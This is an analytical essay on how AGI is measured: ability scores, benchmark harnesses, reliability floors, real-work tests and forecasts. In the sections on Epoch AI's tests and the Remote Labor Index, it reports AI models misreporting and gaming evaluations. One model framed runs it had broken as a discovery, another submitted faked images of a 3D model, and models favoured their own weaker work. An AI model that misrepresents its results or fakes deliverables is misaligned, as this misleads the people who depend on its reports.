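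An AI can earn up to 10 points for each of ten broad abilities, and 100 points is AGI. Each broad ability's points are divided among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for induction (working out a rule from examples), two each for deduction and for understanding what other people know, and one each for planning and adaptation. GPT-5 earned half the points for induction, none for adaptation, and full marks for the rest, so it scored 7 out of 10.

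| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that satisfies several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
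| Long-term memory storage | Recall what came up in yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out text quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples instead of setting a fixed benchmark, and anyone can then grade a model by hand with the best tests available at the time. That makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the questions, but two careful graders could give the same model different scores. Full marks are also a higher standard than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests, because they represent someone who has mastered every area rather than someone with a college degree.

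More than a year later, nobody seems to have published a score for Astra or any other 2026 model. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. This is a pity, because they designed the method to replace the kind of argument that broke out in September.

One of the definition's co-authors did predict how the score would change. Khoja and Hiscott's *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (October 2025) reviewed GPT-5's weaknesses and concluded that ordinary engineering could probably fix nearly all of them. On one set of spatial reasoning tasks, for instance, GPT-5 scored 70.8%, up from 43.8% for GPT-4o the year before, while people averaged 88.9%. But even the best models were only slightly better than chance at noticing when a video showed something physically impossible.

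The exception was long-term memory storage, which Khoja thought needed a breakthrough, perhaps one as big as the one that produced the first reasoning models. He gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident. A model could pass 95% with only a little over half the points for memory storage, but it would need full marks for everything else.

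Whether Astra would still get zero for memory depends on what counts as remembering. Some of the tasks only require recalling a shared grocery list or what the user said yesterday, which a harness that saves notes can do. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that keeping everything in a model's working memory takes a lot of computation and won't work for tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience, and that searching stored documents is no substitute for learning.

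This fits poorly with their own method, which grades AI by whether it can do the tasks. Morris and colleagues hold that a definition of AGI should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, and by that principle notes should count whenever they work. The better argument against notes is that they don't always work. A fair tester would let Astra keep its notes but give it tasks for which notes are a poor substitute, such as learning over a month how a particular office likes its accounts done. If Astra failed, the weakness would be real regardless of how the score treated grocery lists.

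### How to combine ten scores

Suppose that Astra, or some later model, scored 100% for nine abilities and 0% for memory storage. Its average would be 90%, which sounds close to AGI, but its geometric mean would be 0%, because that method multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. The harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals of the scores and then inverts the result, gives low scores even more weight. The strictest rule is to take the lowest score.

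| Nine abilities | Tenth ability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% | 1% | 90% | 63% | 9% | 1% |
| 100% | 50% | 95% | 93% | 91% | 50% |

The choice makes little difference when the weakest ability is merely mediocre, but an enormous difference when it is close to zero. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean is wrong for general intelligence because it lets excellent mathematics make up for having no memory. His alternative starts from a formula that includes all these rules as special cases:

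AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean, and when p is −1, the harmonic mean. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0 and the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. The lower p is, the less a strength can make up for a weakness. Fourati averages the results for all values of p between −1 and 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% (his starting figure, rather than 57%) to 24%.

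Those figures look more precise than they are. The formula breaks down for scores of zero when p is zero or negative, so Fourati replaces each zero with a floor of one millionth. Without this floor, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 0% instead of 16%, and with a floor a million times smaller, the same scores would give about 4%. He also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on a difficult reasoning benchmark, but percentages on unrelated scales can easily be close by chance.

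His more informative simulation, of a later model, raises only GPT-5's memory storage score, from 0% to 30%. The arithmetic mean rises by just 3 points, while the geometric mean rises from 16% to about 55%. A modest improvement in memory would therefore hardly matter under the arithmetic mean, but would be the most important advance a developer could make under the geometric mean.

Fourati is right that abilities depend on one another. A bookkeeper who forgot everything overnight would be a poor bookkeeper, however good at arithmetic. But Fourati goes too far when he says that a system that fails completely at memory or perception can't be general. Someone blind from birth would score zero for visual processing, so a geometric mean would put that person's general intelligence at zero, which is plainly wrong. People can do without some abilities far more easily than others, and no formula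 that treats all ten alike can reflect this. Hendrycks and colleagues sensibly recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

### Which people, and which tasks

The score also depends on how the abilities are weighted and which ones are included. Hendrycks and colleagues weight every broad ability equally to reward breadth, and they admit that other weights could be reasonable. Other lists of abilities could be reasonable too. The ten abilities in the framework that Burnell and colleagues announced in March 2026 include attention, social cognition and metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking), but not general knowledge, mathematics, or reading and writing. Those three supplied 29 of GPT-5's 57 points. If they were dropped and the other seven kept equal weights, GPT-5 would score 40% and GPT-4 would score 13%.

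Requiring physical work changes the verdict most. If AGI has to be able to cook in a stranger's kitchen, one of five tests Marcus proposed in 2022, a model that only produces text fails. Morris and colleagues treat physical skill as something that makes a system more general but that AGI doesn't need, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave it out because they want to measure only the mind. OpenAI's Charter doesn't specify whether physical work counts. Much economically valuable work is physical, but OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, which Morris and colleagues take as a sign that it didn't mean to include robots.

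The verdict also depends on which people we compare the AI with. Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that "human-level" has no fixed meaning because people differ so much in ability, education, culture and access to tools. Morris and colleagues ask whether the people should be allowed to use tools, including AI tools, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. A self-driving car should arguably be compared with a driver who has modern safety features, since that is the realistic alternative. But if a bookkeeper may use Astra, then Astra has to outperform a bookkeeper with Astra, and a model could replace most of what bookkeepers do without ever passing that test.

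"Human-level" is still a useful term. "Tall" has no fixed meaning either, yet people can agree that someone two metres tall is tall. If an AI beat nearly everyone at nearly everything, the choice of comparison group would hardly matter. It matters a great deal for Astra because it is far above most people at some tasks and may be below them at others.

### Is there one general ability to measure?

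These arguments about weights would matter much less if AI's abilities rose and fell together, because then almost any mixture of tests would rank models in the same order. Human abilities do this to some extent. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed a single underlying factor, g, for general intelligence. One factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation between people in test results.

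Krakauer looked for the same pattern in AI, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. He used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, this combination accounted for 90% of the variation, much more than in people. On four benchmarks, its share was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It fell to 80% for those from the next six months, and to 64% for those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024.

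He interprets the fall as a sign that models have begun to specialise, with some better at searching for answers to hard problems and others at recalling a wide range of facts. If so, any single score for AI will become less informative, and inferring one ability from another will become less reliable.

But the evidence for the fall is weak. The last period includes only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm a second factor. With four models and four benchmarks, the largest factor has to account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores are random. Several of the benchmarks were also close to saturation by then. When every model scores around 95%, the small remaining differences may be mostly noise, which doesn't correlate across benchmarks. The early figures have the opposite problem, because newer models were better than old ones at everything, and that produces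 a strong common factor whatever is happening inside the models.

Even a strong common factor wouldn't show that AI had reached the human level. It describes how models differ from one another, not how good they are, so a group of models that all score badly could still have a perfect common factor. None of the benchmarks tested whether a model could remember something from a week earlier. A factor that predicts mathematics scores from programming scores may not help predict the abilities that AI lacks.

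### Is AGI always relative?

Majumdar tries to show mathematically that nobody can say a system simply is AGI. In his formal definition, an agent is AGI only relative to a family of tasks, the frequency with which each task comes up, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of time, computing power and other resources. An agent's generality is then its average score, weighted by how often it meets each task:

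generality = sum over all tasks of (frequency of task × score on task)

Suppose an AI scores 95% on bookkeeping and 20% on beekeeping, and the pass mark is an average of 80%. If nine tasks in ten are bookkeeping, it averages 87.5% and passes, but if the tasks are evenly split, the same AI averages 57.5% and fails.

Majumdar derives four results from this set-up. First, whether a system is AGI always depends on the mix of tasks. Second, an arbitrarily small change in that mix can mean that a system no longer counts as AGI. Third, there is a limit to how far an agent with limited resources can transfer what it has learned to new kinds of task. Fourth, no computer program, including the AI itself, can reliably certify that a system is AGI.

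Under Majumdar's definition, AGI depends on the mix of tasks because he built the mix into the definition. Other definitions can avoid this. If an AI did at least as well as a particular person on every task in a family, its average would be at least as high as that person's under any mix of those tasks. Someone would still have to specify the family of tasks and the person, but not how often each task comes up. So Majumdar exaggerates when he says that claims of AGI without a stated mix are undefined.

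The result about small changes is also less alarming than it sounds. If scores run from 0% to 100%, replacing 1% of the tasks can change the average by at most one percentage point. As with any exam, a small change can alter the verdict only for an AI that was already close to the pass mark.

A more worrying kind of small change leaves the tasks almost the same but considerably alters the AI's performance. Khoja and Hiscott describe an engineer who enlarged some visual puzzles without altering their logic, after which models did much worse. People would hardly have noticed the change. We would have to test Astra to find out whether it has weaknesses like this, because a theorem can't show this.

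The result about certification draws on Rice's theorem, under which no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. The theorem also applies to whether a program sorts lists correctly, yet engineers check sorting programs every day, because they only need good evidence about the particular program they are checking. For an AI with a time limit on each task, they can run it on a large random sample of tasks and estimate how often it succeeds, which falls short of proof, but human bookkeepers don't have to prove their reliability either.

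The useful part of the paper is its list of what a claim of AGI leaves out. Anyone who says Astra is or isn't AGI should be able to name the tasks, the scoring rule, the people it was compared with and the resources it could use.

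## Whether high test scores carry over to real work

An employer can't tell from a model's test score of nearly 100% whether it can keep the company's accounts, even if testers have agreed on the tasks, the scoring rule, the people in the comparison and the resources an AI may use. ARC-AGI-3, which Greg Brockman declared saturated in September, is one of the more carefully designed tests of AI, but its results are still easy to misread.

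### One model, two scores

Each ARC-AGI-3 task is a small two-dimensional puzzle game without instructions. People see the game on a screen, while a model gets a text version of each frame and the level number. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and the player has to learn how they behave by trial and error.

A program could eventually solve such a game by trying everything, so ARC Prize counts actions as well as wins. Before the launch, it had about 500 members of the public play the games, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. It then calculated the median number of actions for each level among the people who completed it. An AI that needs twice that many actions has learned the level less efficiently than people do, even if it finishes.

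This baseline leaves out everyone who got stuck, so it is higher than the average player's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public set of games. A model can therefore score well below 100% and still play better than most people.

On a less public set of games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which gives every model the same simple interface and carries over only the model's own notes from one turn to the next. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's software, which also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and summarises the conversation when it gets too long. That run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard harness.

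After its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, OpenAI worked out in July why these settings matter so much. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a list of past moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI fixed both problems, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. A low score under the standard harness therefore doesn't show that a model is unable to plan.

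According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoids company-specific settings to keep the comparison between models fair. If every company used its own harness, nobody could tell whether a high score came from a better model or from better software around it. OpenAI is right about what its customers get, but a standard harness is the better way to compare models. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, though it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. That seems reasonable, since an AGI should be able to write useful notes for itself.

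People have sometimes confused the two scores. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that OpenAI declared the AGI era based on the 99.9%, although ARC Prize published both figures on the same day. Anyone who compares that 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% is comparing harnesses as well as models. With the standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months, still a very large improvement.

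The gap between the harnesses has narrowed only a little since then. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapted harness and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz reports elsewhere that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard harness, but ARC Prize's results page lists it at 97.72%, evidently with an adapted one. Which of the two models is ahead therefore depends on the harness.

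Neither score would settle whether a model is AGI. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it said that saturating it would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The games have a narrow scope and fixed rules, and the same action in the same position always has the same result. Each game also ends once the player reaches its goal. In bookkeeping, by contrast, suppliers change their terms without notice, and the work continues for as long as the company operates.

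### A model, a harness or a company

A claim that Astra can do something might refer to the model alone or to the model in a particular harness. In another of ARC Prize's experiments, Astra could write and run its own code while it played. It built tools for each game, and in the maze it added separate programs for navigation, combat and predicting the patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human players had no such help.

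Burnell and colleagues advise testing the whole system. That is right for an employer, who will never use a model without a harness, but less helpful to someone who wants to know whether models themselves are getting more intelligent.

People also credit one model with the work of a company's other systems. AGI Society notes that the Navier–Stokes proof came out within days of the September announcements, so it was natural to read it as one of Astra's achievements. But an internal model had found the proof, and Astra only formalised it. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language so strict that a computer can check every step. That is difficult, but a mathematician who can do it may not know how to find a proof.

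The proof still bears on whether AGI is near, since companies tend to release such internal models, or their successors, some months later. But if OpenAI's staff decided which model should do which part of the work, the proof is partly evidence of what people can do with several AI systems. That is impressive, but most definitions of AGI require one system that can manage the whole job.

### The ceiling and the floor

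Most benchmarks measure something close to a model's ceiling, the hardest thing it can do when all goes well. Its floor is what it can do every time. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering a certain question correctly, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of four attempts is right is 99.99%, but the chance that all four are right is only 66%:

ceiling = 1 − (1 − 0.9)⁴ = 99.99%

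floor = 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

A mathematician can use a model that is only sometimes right, because one correct proof is enough and a computer can reject the wrong ones. Bookkeeping requires consistent accuracy. A model that reads 98% of invoices correctly will get about four wrong in a batch of 200, and someone has to find them.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can answer 544 questions that are supposed to be easy for people. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, and those in the same family pose the same kind of problem with different names, layouts or details. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools.

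The paper's main measure of the floor is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right if it answers each of a family's four questions four times. The researchers estimate this from the six attempts at each question. A single wrong answer among a family's 24 attempts cuts the score for that family from 100% to 33%, because only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four attempts from six avoid the wrong one.

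| Model | Right on a single try | At least one of 16 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try but averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. The stricter rule turns small differences between models into large ones. Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right.

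The study doesn't show that AI is less reliable than people at simple things. Four people answered one question from each family, and they were right 90.8% of the time on average. The twelve best models all did better than that on a single try. The 90.8% also overstates people's accuracy, because the researchers had already removed every family whose question fewer than three of the four people could answer. If a person's mistakes were independent, someone who is right 90.8% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. Nobody asked the four people to repeat the test, but real people might do better than 21%, since they would probably miss the same questions again.

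The researchers kept an easy question only if at least one of a handful of models from the first half of 2026 had got it wrong. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the resulting questions aren't a fair sample of easy ones, and models make far fewer mistakes on everyday simple questions than these scores suggest. However, 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, and they still got some of them wrong.

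The exam does show that models and people find different things hard. Models almost always got logical deduction right, where people did worst, but had more trouble with counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, and thinking for longer hardly helped with these. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its floor rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions.

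This matters for anyone who supervises an AI. An experienced manager knows roughly where a new employee will slip up and checks those places. That knowledge transfers badly to a machine that can work out a long chain of deductions but miscounts keys on a ring. Asking the model again may not help either. GPT-6.2 Astra's answers were right 97.8% of the time. If its errors had been independent, it would have given 16 right answers in a row only 70% of the time. It did so 92.4% of the time because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. That makes it more reliable overall, but a second attempt will usually repeat the mistake.

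Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, thinks simple errors are no longer the main problem. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2, which he tried before its release, "almost" AGI. He defines AGI as an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He still found areas where the model falls well behind people, but says these gaps are harder to describe than they used to be. The exam suggests that he overrates how well AI handles pictures. But tests by a research group that tried to replace some of its own staff support his view on longer pieces of work.

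### One employer's attempt to automate itself

Epoch AI, which publishes the ECI, also tests whether models could do its own staff's jobs. In October it gave six models 11 tasks based on its work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). People graded the results against a list of what Epoch would require of an employee, and work passed only if it met every requirement.

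*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. If those were the easy requirements, the models were less than two-thirds of the way to doing the job. Someone also still has to find and fix the parts that fall short, and if that takes as long as doing the task from scratch, the employer has gained nothing.

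A benchmark with one right answer would not catch these failures. In a pilot experiment testing other models, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of their responses so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style, but produced a chart so crowded that readers would have struggled to see the point. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as writing code or analysing data, and worse on those that called for judgement.

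Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, a serious weakness in a system that is supposed to check its own work.

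Fable 5.2 scored about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though Epoch's own index of benchmarks puts the two roughly level. The other tests don't agree on which is better either:

| Test | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 79% | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted harness | 97.7% | 100% |
| Humanity's First Exam, single try | 93.4% | 97.8% |
| Humanity's First Exam, all 16 right | 73.7% | 92.4% |
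| Epoch AI's own work | 82% | 65% |

Of the two models, the one that was more reliable on simple questions did worse at Epoch's work. Two models are too few to establish a general rule, but we would expect this result if Krakauer is right that models have begun to specialise.

Epoch's result is limited evidence because it comes from a handful of tasks at one research organisation with high standards. People's first drafts often miss some requirements too. More importantly, Epoch removes tasks that models have learned to do. It dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch's staff now use AI for part of that work. If testers keep removing the tasks AI can do, they will keep finding that AI can't do the rest. The removed tasks are also evidence of progress, and anyone who quotes the headline result should count them.

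### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from real freelance assignments in fields including architecture, animation, audio and game development. Its 240 projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished product. Scale Labs explains that three people compare the result with what a paid professional delivered and decide by majority whether it meets the standard. The automation rate is the share of projects that meet it.

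When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Import AI (2026) reported Fable 5's original figure, 16.1%. By either figure, the best agent failed more than four-fifths of the projects but completed about six times as many as the best agent nine months earlier.

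Some of that improvement came from the harness. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) describes how one agent did the work while a second, playing a demanding client, opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent them back for correction until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget for each project was $150 for Fable 5, because its maker charges more, and $50 for the other models. US export controls also interrupted the test, so Fable 5 had attempted only 218 projects when the center first published its score. Even if it had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%, still well ahead of the rest.

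The center also tried replacing the human judges with AI, which would have made the test much cheaper. The AI judges ranked the models in roughly the right order but overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of its 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the model and inspecting its shape. Judging such work requires much of the skill needed to do it. These results, along with Epoch's finding that models prefer their own output, are reasons to be wary of any claim about real work that relies on AI graders.

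The July results predate GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, so it would be a mistake to quote 15.8% in December as the automation rate of the best current models. Two more doublings would bring the rate to 63%, but it would be just as much of a mistake to assume that they have happened.

Newer models have results on a test of simulated office work from Zapier, a company that sells automation software. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* says that each task sets up a small imaginary company with its own inboxes, spreadsheets and customer records, and gives the agent a request that an employee might receive. The score depends only on the state of the company's data afterwards, not on what the agent says it has done. GPT-6.2 Astra had the best score in the human resources tasks, at 43.33%. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 41.4% on the whole benchmark, according to figures that AGI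 Society quotes from OpenAI, but 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

Few people who could solve nearly all of those math problems would fail at more than half of a company's routine requests. But without scores from office workers on AutomationBench, we can't tell how far 41.4% is below a person's score. Zapier chose the tasks and sells a product for doing them, so an independent test would be better evidence. Still, a model's success at very hard mathematics is a poor guide to how well it will do ordinary office work.

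### Time horizons inside the companies

If test results don't carry over fully to work, forecasts that rely on tests will be too early. Ramez Naam has tried to estimate by how much. He compared the horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own staff's work with the METR-style horizons expected from the same models' ECI scores. At an 80% success rate, the expected horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. The *AI 2027* scenario implied horizons more than 110 times as long as either.

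Naam also gives much larger ratios. He estimates that the best models should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours by 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of only about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

The 26.7 hours looks too high, however. METR's figure for the Mythos preview in May was 3 hours and 6 minutes. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months after that, it would have been about six and a half hours by September. That is around 32 times OpenAI's figure and 43 times Google's, close to Naam's ratios of 33 and 41 for matched models. Those ratios are therefore believable as a description of the numbers, but the ratios of 133 and 177 probably result in good part from how he converted ECI scores into hours.

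The two kinds of horizon may not measure the same thing, so AI isn't necessarily 33 times worse at real work than at tests. METR times skilled people who are new to a task. An employee who already knows the code might need two hours for work that would take such a person eight. If a company counts that as a two-hour task, the horizon will look four times shorter even though the AI is equally capable. Staff also choose which tasks to give AI. They may give it only the jobs they expect it to manage, which would lengthen the internal horizon, or the problems they are already stuck on, which would shorten it.

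Impossible tasks could make an even bigger difference. METR's tasks all have a solution, but at work people regularly ask for things that nobody could deliver, because the data doesn't exist or the idea was never going to work. If 15% of requests were impossible, an AI would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to succeed at 80% overall. On METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6, the odds of success are 1 to 1 at a task length of 12 hours and 4 to 1 at about 70 minutes, so quadrupling the odds means making the task about ten times shorter. A 94% success rate is odds of 16 to 1, so the tasks would have to be about ten times shorter again. Impossible requests alone would therefore account for a tenfold gap between the 80% horizon on METR's tasks and the one at work. If more than a fifth of requests were impossible, no AI could have an 80% horizon at work, however capable it was.

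The objections Naam has received include that some tasks are impossible, that the ECI may be the wrong measure, and that Anthropic, whose data he doesn't have, may be far ahead. None of these removes the basic difficulty for people who extrapolate METR's chart. Real work includes vague requests, missing data and colleagues' unwritten knowledge, and an AI that replaces employees will have to cope with all of it. But an unknown part of the 33-fold gap reflects how people measured the horizons.

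Even if the whole gap is real, how much it matters depends on whether it stays the same size. A constant 33-fold gap would only delay the trend. Since 33 is about 2 to the power of 5, AI at work would reach any given horizon about five doublings later than AI on tests.

| Gap | Doublings | Delay in months if horizons double every 7 months | Every 4 | Every 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33-fold | 5.0 | 35 | 20 | 18 |
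| 41-fold | 5.4 | 38 | 21 | 19 |
| 133-fold | 7.1 | 49 | 28 | 25 |

At the recent pace, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about a year and a half. Going from 12-minute tasks to tasks that take a working month of 167 hours requires 9.7 doublings, which would take a little over three years at one doubling every four months. That is much later than METR's chart suggests, but people who think AGI is near could accept it without changing their views much.

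A widening gap is a more serious problem for them, because it changes the pace as well as the starting point. If the gap itself keeps doubling, the growth rates subtract:

1 / (doubling time at work) = 1 / (doubling time on tests) − 1 / (doubling time of the gap)

If horizons on tests double every four months and the gap doubles every eight, horizons at work double every eight months (1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8 doublings per month). A horizon of one working month would then be about six and a half years away instead of three. If the gap doubled every four months, AI would keep improving on tests but not at work.

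Naam believes the gap is widening. Between June and October, he writes, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly than the METR trend or *AI 2027* would predict. If that continued for another year or two, it would be among the best evidence against short timelines. But four months at one company is a very short record, and staff may have started handing over more ambitious work during that time. Naam's method of estimating the test horizons could also make the gap appear to widen when it isn't. If he assumes slightly too much extra task length for each ECI point, the error will compound as scores rise, and the expected horizon will move further and further from the real one.

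## The claim of ten times the progress and a tenth of the change

Many people feel that over the past few years AI has advanced ten times as much as they expected and changed the world a tenth as much. AI can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but someone who had a desk job in 2022 probably still has one and still sees a dentist.

If the claim is true, it seems relevant to AGI, though people could draw opposite conclusions from it. They could conclude that the machines can't be as capable as their test scores suggest, or that they are and society is slow to use them. But the numbers hold up for a few things, are far off for many others, and are backwards for the revenue of AI companies.

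### Altman's version

OpenAI and its chief executive have drawn the same contrast without the numbers. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says many at the company found it strange that "not much about the world changed" when AI passed the popular version of the Turing test.

In May 2026 Sam Altman told a conference in Sydney that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about many of its technological predictions, according to TechRadar's *'I'm delighted to be wrong about this'*. But he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and said he was delighted to be wrong.

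He went further in a podcast released on 23 August. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* reports that he had expected disruption soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023. "The economy just has so much inertia," he said. People keep buying from the same companies, much as they kept visiting Blockbuster after Netflix began sending DVDs by post. He concluded that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines", but didn't say how far off the timelines now are or which of OpenAI's forecasts were wrong.

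Altman has reasons to describe the transition as gentle. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Admits It’s Going to Take a Long Time Before AI* calls his remarks a camouflaged sales pitch, made while people were protesting against data centres and worrying about inequality. The Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’* (2026) quotes him in the same interview calling society's "built-in inertia" probably a good feature. He may well be sincere, but his memory of what he used to expect is weaker evidence than a written forecast that someone later scored.

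Dwarkesh Patel has put the contrast more carefully, in a line that Epoch AI quotes. He wrote that models become "more impressive" at the rate that people with short timelines predict, but "more useful" at the rate that people with long timelines predict. His version compares progress with two sets of predictions, so each camp is right about one thing and neither has to be wrong by a factor of ten.

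### What "ten times" could mean

Suppose forecasters expected the time horizon to keep doubling every seven months, but it doubled every three and a half months instead. After 14 months, it would be 16 times its starting length instead of the expected four times. Progress counted in doublings would be twice as fast as expected, but the horizon would be four times as long as expected and would have grown by five times as much (15 times its starting length instead of three).

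The figure also grows over time, even if progress stays only twice as fast as expected. The horizon would be ten times as long as expected after 23 months and a hundred times as long after 46. Someone who says that AI has advanced ten times as much as expected may therefore be describing forecasts that underestimated the pace by a factor of two.

Benchmark percentages have the opposite problem. They can't go above 100%, so a forecast of 60% can never turn out ten times too low. Percentage scores also make early progress look small. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), Benjamin Todd admits that he used to treat a rise from 2% to 4% more like one from 10% to 12%. If scores are growing exponentially, it is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%.

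Then there is the question of who did the expecting. Nearly any amount of progress will have surprised somebody.

### How forecasts of progress turned out

The AI Digest surveyed 421 people around the end of 2024, asking them to forecast the state of AI a year later. They were mostly early in their careers and expected a great deal from AI. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI reviewed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The last column below shows the actual change divided by the change the median forecaster expected.

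| What they forecast | At the time | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Actual change ÷ expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
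| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 |

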